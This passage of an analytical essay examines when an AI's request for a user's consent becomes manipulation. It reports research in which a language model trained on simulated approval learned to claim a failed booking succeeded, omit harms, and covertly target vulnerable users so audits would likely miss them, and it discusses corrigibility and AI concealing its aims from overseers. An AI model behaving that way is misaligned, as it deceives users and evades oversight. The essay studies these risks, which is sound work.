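Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose scores should count and find a fault in each. The most cautious rule lets the AI act only if every version of the person it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, this may prevent the AI from acting. The Ines who likes running her own finances and the Ines who has learned to love delegating might well disagree too, in which case the AI would have to leave her savings alone. This is safe, but it takes the decision away from her. The model counts her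 consent only through its effect on the scores, so it does not separately represent her authority to agree to something she may later regret.

### What a trained model learned to do

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model would learn to steer people to win their approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other AI models playing the users.

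In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if the model admitted it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to discourage the user from going, for example by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In another, users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and later gave better ratings if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the harms, much as Ines's AI might learn not to mention the roof.

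The model also learned to single out users who were easy to lead, even when Williams and colleagues gave that trait to only 2% of the simulated users in therapy-like conversations. It recognised them from details of their background and encouraged their harmful wishes, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. At that rate, an auditor who read 100 of these conversations at random would have a 13% chance of seeing none with such a user.

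The two remedies they tried worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another AI to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

These experiments show that training on approval can produce targeted steering, but they don't measure how often it does so in real products. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call the smoking setting unrealistic. Sharma and colleagues found little change in harmful behaviour when they used one real preference model to choose between replies, though this is a milder test than repeated retraining.

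### Removing the incentive

A developer could try to define manipulation and penalise the AI for it. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes reviews attempts to distinguish manipulation from good influence, which he calls counsel. He sets a high standard because he is thinking of future AI that learns somewhat as a human brain does and may come to understand people extremely well.

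In 2024, Max Harms proposed, as a stopgap, penalising an AI for any difference between a person's values and what those values would have been had the AI done nothing. Harms admitted that this would discourage even a harmless conversation about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought the problem was worse, because even a plain fact can change what someone wants.

In the discussion that followed, Harms replied that such facts usually change a person's plans, not her final values. An AI may tell someone that the shop is closed, which changes her plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much she cares about pigs by telling her intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection, though he doesn't know how to build such an abstract distinction into the systems he studies.

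The baseline would detect an AI that spent a year making Ines fond of delegating, if she would otherwise have kept wanting to run her own finances. But it would miss an AI that put the risk in the last line or asked just after a disappointing bank statement. Either tactic can change what she does with her savings without changing what she fundamentally cares about, so Harms's distinction protects her values better than her consent.

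Another approach is to limit how much an AI may affect a person, since changing her goals affects much of what she does afterwards. Kanwal and Tran propose capping how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both in a single step and in total, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline policy. Byrnes objects that limits on impact can't separate advice from manipulation, because good advice can also change someone's life. The effect of a single request may also be too small for a limit to catch. Moving one sentence to the end of a message would hardly change Ines's preferences, but it might get her to sign.

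The developer might also make the AI indifferent to what the person ends up wanting. It would then give Ines relevant information without shaping it to produce a particular answer. In the earlier model, this would be like picking one of the 20 presentations at random, so a yes would again be good evidence that the plan suited her.

Byrnes thinks this fits our intuitions about manipulation well, but he rejects it because he wants future AI to explain new and difficult ideas. He doubts an AI can explain them without caring whether the listener understands. It has to notice where she is confused and work out how to clear up the confusion. Because people's beliefs and desires are entangled, an AI that plans what she will understand is also partly planning what she will want.

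One commenter suggested that the AI could try to help the person fully understand the evidence without aiming for any verdict. If she understood an argument and still dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI wouldn't look for a way around the prejudice. Another thought that an AI worried about someone's decision should leave a note explaining the worry, not build it into its framing.

Both suggestions seem practical for a savings plan. A developer could score the AI on whether Ines can afterwards say what the plan costs, what could go wrong and what will happen if she refuses, and give it the same score whether she says yes or no. The score for this part of its work would have to exclude the return on her savings, or the AI would again have an incentive to steer her answer. Someone would also have to choose the questions, and the AI might neglect any fact they didn't cover. But deciding what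 Ines needs to know is easier than defining manipulation, and doctors and courts already attempt this kind of decision.

Many people who work on language models would probably skip the definition and train the AI on human judgements of which conversations are good and which are bad. Byrnes objects that a capable AI could gradually shift those judgements. A commenter replied that people can still draw the line well enough to get a future they like. They could tell the AI to report anything they might consider manipulative and then veto what they dislike.

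Another commenter answered that an AI with a strong goal of its own would have a reason to keep people from asking the awkward question. Someone in the middle of a conversation might also accept methods she would have rejected beforehand. With current assistants, it helps that people outside the conversation can be the judges. Ines's daughter could read the transcript of the request before the AI had tried to persuade her of anything. This protection would weaken if the same AI talked to the whole family every day.

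### Does manipulation depend on free will?

Byrnes thinks the line between advice and manipulation is hard to draw because it rests on a confused idea of free will. We tend to treat a choice as starting inside a person, with no earlier cause. If a man lies to his neighbour about what a button does and she presses it, the act seems to start with his will rather than hers, so we say he manipulated her.

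But his choice had causes too, as does every choice, including the ones we call free. Byrnes concludes that the intuition is incoherent. He adds that people choose between words like "inspiration" and "manipulation" according to whether they like the influence, so a speech's admirers may call it inspiration while its critics call it manipulation.

He worries that the idea will have less influence on an AI as it gets better at predicting people. Someone who balances a pile of rocks doesn't wonder whether she is respecting the rocks' choices. An AI that could model people in similar detail might likewise see them as systems that respond predictably to what it does. A rule against manipulation might then barely constrain its plans.

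Several commenters replied that we can describe manipulation without assuming that choices are uncaused. One described deception as a speaker using falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give the listener false beliefs, which the listener then acts on in a way that serves the speaker. Another noted that on compatibilist views, a choice can be both caused and free. Byrnes answered that he had brought up free will to get readers to consider that manipulation might have no precise definition, not to settle the matter. His case against the proposed definitions doesn't depend on free will.

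The commenters seem right about the concept. Kiener's test, for example, depends on whether the asker could justify its method to Ines, and that question makes sense even if her answer has causes. Prediction is a more serious difficulty, because an AI that already knows how Ines would reply to all 20 presentations can't choose one without knowing which answer it is choosing. A developer could reduce this difficulty by hiding the predictions from the part of the system that words the request, much as Wu and colleagues separated their permission predictor from the model doing the task.

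One commenter also proposed a test that an auditor could try, which is to see how much the results of an AI's conversations depend on the person. An AI that wants the world to have pink ponies will persuade everyone it talks to to want them, whatever they were like beforehand, while the results of good counsel depend much more on the person. In the earlier model, an AI that chose among 20 presentations got a yes from almost everyone the plan suited and from most of the people it didn't suit. An auditor who saw almost everyone agreeing would have reason to investigate, but would need an independent way to tell whom the plan suited.

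### Does the AI have to know what Ines should want?

In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Stuart Armstrong argues that an AI can't reliably avoid manipulating people unless it knows their true values. A *corrigible* AI is roughly one that helps its user and keeps the user in control. Armstrong imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is dividing his money among his grandnephews and asks for the family photo albums. The billionaire won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could change the will by putting charming pictures of one grandnephew on top. It would be better to bring a representative selection, or to ask the billionaire what criteria he wants to use and choose pictures relevant to them.

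Now suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows he also values flattery and would admit it after a little coaxing. It is unclear whether the valet should coax him or, if not, whether he should still choose pictures with flattery in mind. The problem is worse if the billionaire instead wants to give to charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good, because whatever the valet emphasises will help create the values the billionaire then uses to choose.

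Armstrong thinks forbidding an AI to use tricks, threats and emotional abuse would be pointless if it could talk anyone into anything during a gentle and enjoyable hour. He concludes that we have to judge the AI by comparing where the person ends up with an ideal of where she should have ended up. The AI would then need to know her true values, and if it knew them, it might as well pursue them directly.

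Paul Christiano, whose work had prompted the essay, replied that a user can ask the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it says it wants the user to believe something, the user can object and it will stop. An AI that hid its aim would need more and more lies to keep its answers consistent, which would be a much more obvious failure. Armstrong pointed out that the valet could truthfully say he was helping the billionaire write his will.

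Wei Dai raised a case in which an AI openly suggests discussing whether the user should value something and answers every question honestly. But its understanding of moral philosophy is slightly biased, and its clear explanations are very convincing. The user could end up with a mistaken value even though none of his questions revealed a problem.

Armstrong's last step doesn't work for consent. Even if the AI knew exactly what Ines valued, the savings would still be hers, so it would still have to ask. It can also avoid steering her without knowing everything she values. To see that it shouldn't hide the risk to her roof money, it has to know that the roof matters to her, but not whether she should accept the risk. His argument is stronger for the billionaire who wants to learn about charities, or for an AI that spends a year teaching Ines to think about money, because in those cases there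 may be no settled values for the AI to respect.

Armstrong thinks that weaker tools, such as making the AI indifferent, can still be useful. At best, he says, they would make its manipulation a random walk instead of a process with a goal. For one request, that may be the best anyone can do, since any presentation will sway some people. Over many years, random influences could still move Ines far from her original views, but they wouldn't consistently push her towards yes.

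### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI already publish descriptions of how their assistants should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) allows Claude to change people's beliefs and actions only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic treats this as a sign that something has probably gone wrong.

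This standard is close to rational persuasion, with a disclosure test that resembles Kiener's. It allows the AI to show Ines the contract but not to put the risk where she will miss it. The photo of her granddaughter is harder to judge. It looks like an irrelevant appeal to emotion because it has nothing to do with funds, but the AI could comfortably admit using it to get her to read the risks. Evening reminders would pass the disclosure test because the AI sends them openly, so any objection would have to be about the pressure they put on her.

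OpenAI puts more weight on the purpose of steering. Its *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to let its models be used for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. The assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the aim as helping users to "make their own best decisions".

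This comes closer to the idea of an indifferent AI, and its mention of selective emphasis fits the last line well. But it is hard to decide whose agenda the AI is pursuing, since Ines herself told it to get a good return. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it wants its models to follow a chain of command that includes instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and not to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own. That may give the models fewer aims to steer people towards, but a developer or user can also instruct them to pursue one.

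Both standards set rules for how the AI should behave, but they don't determine when a user's consent is valid. If the AI broke those rules, someone would still have to decide whether Ines's yes counted. Anthropic also wrote its constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so a company selling a household finance AI would need to check which kind it was using.

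Both companies say that their models may fall short. Anthropic promises to report where Claude's behaviour differs from what Anthropic intends, for example in its models' system cards. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that OpenAI has begun testing how well its models follow the Model Spec, using prompts that AI systems wrote and experts reviewed. Early results were better than those of the previous May's models, though there was room for improvement. But the tests measure compliance with the whole document, so a model could improve on them without steering people any less.

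Outside researchers have tested something closer to steering. Their benchmark of how well assistants support human agency separately measures whether they avoid manipulating users' values. Anthropic's models supported human agency most overall but did worst on that measure. The benchmark appeared before the 2026 constitution, so it doesn't show how well newer models follow that constitution.

None of these results seems to show how often Claude or ChatGPT steers a user who is deciding whether to give permission. Anthropic or OpenAI could test this by having its assistant ask for permission in a task that goes better if the user agrees, then in the same task with nothing depending on the answer. If the assistant mentioned the risks later in the first set of requests, or left them out, it would be steering users even if every sentence was true.
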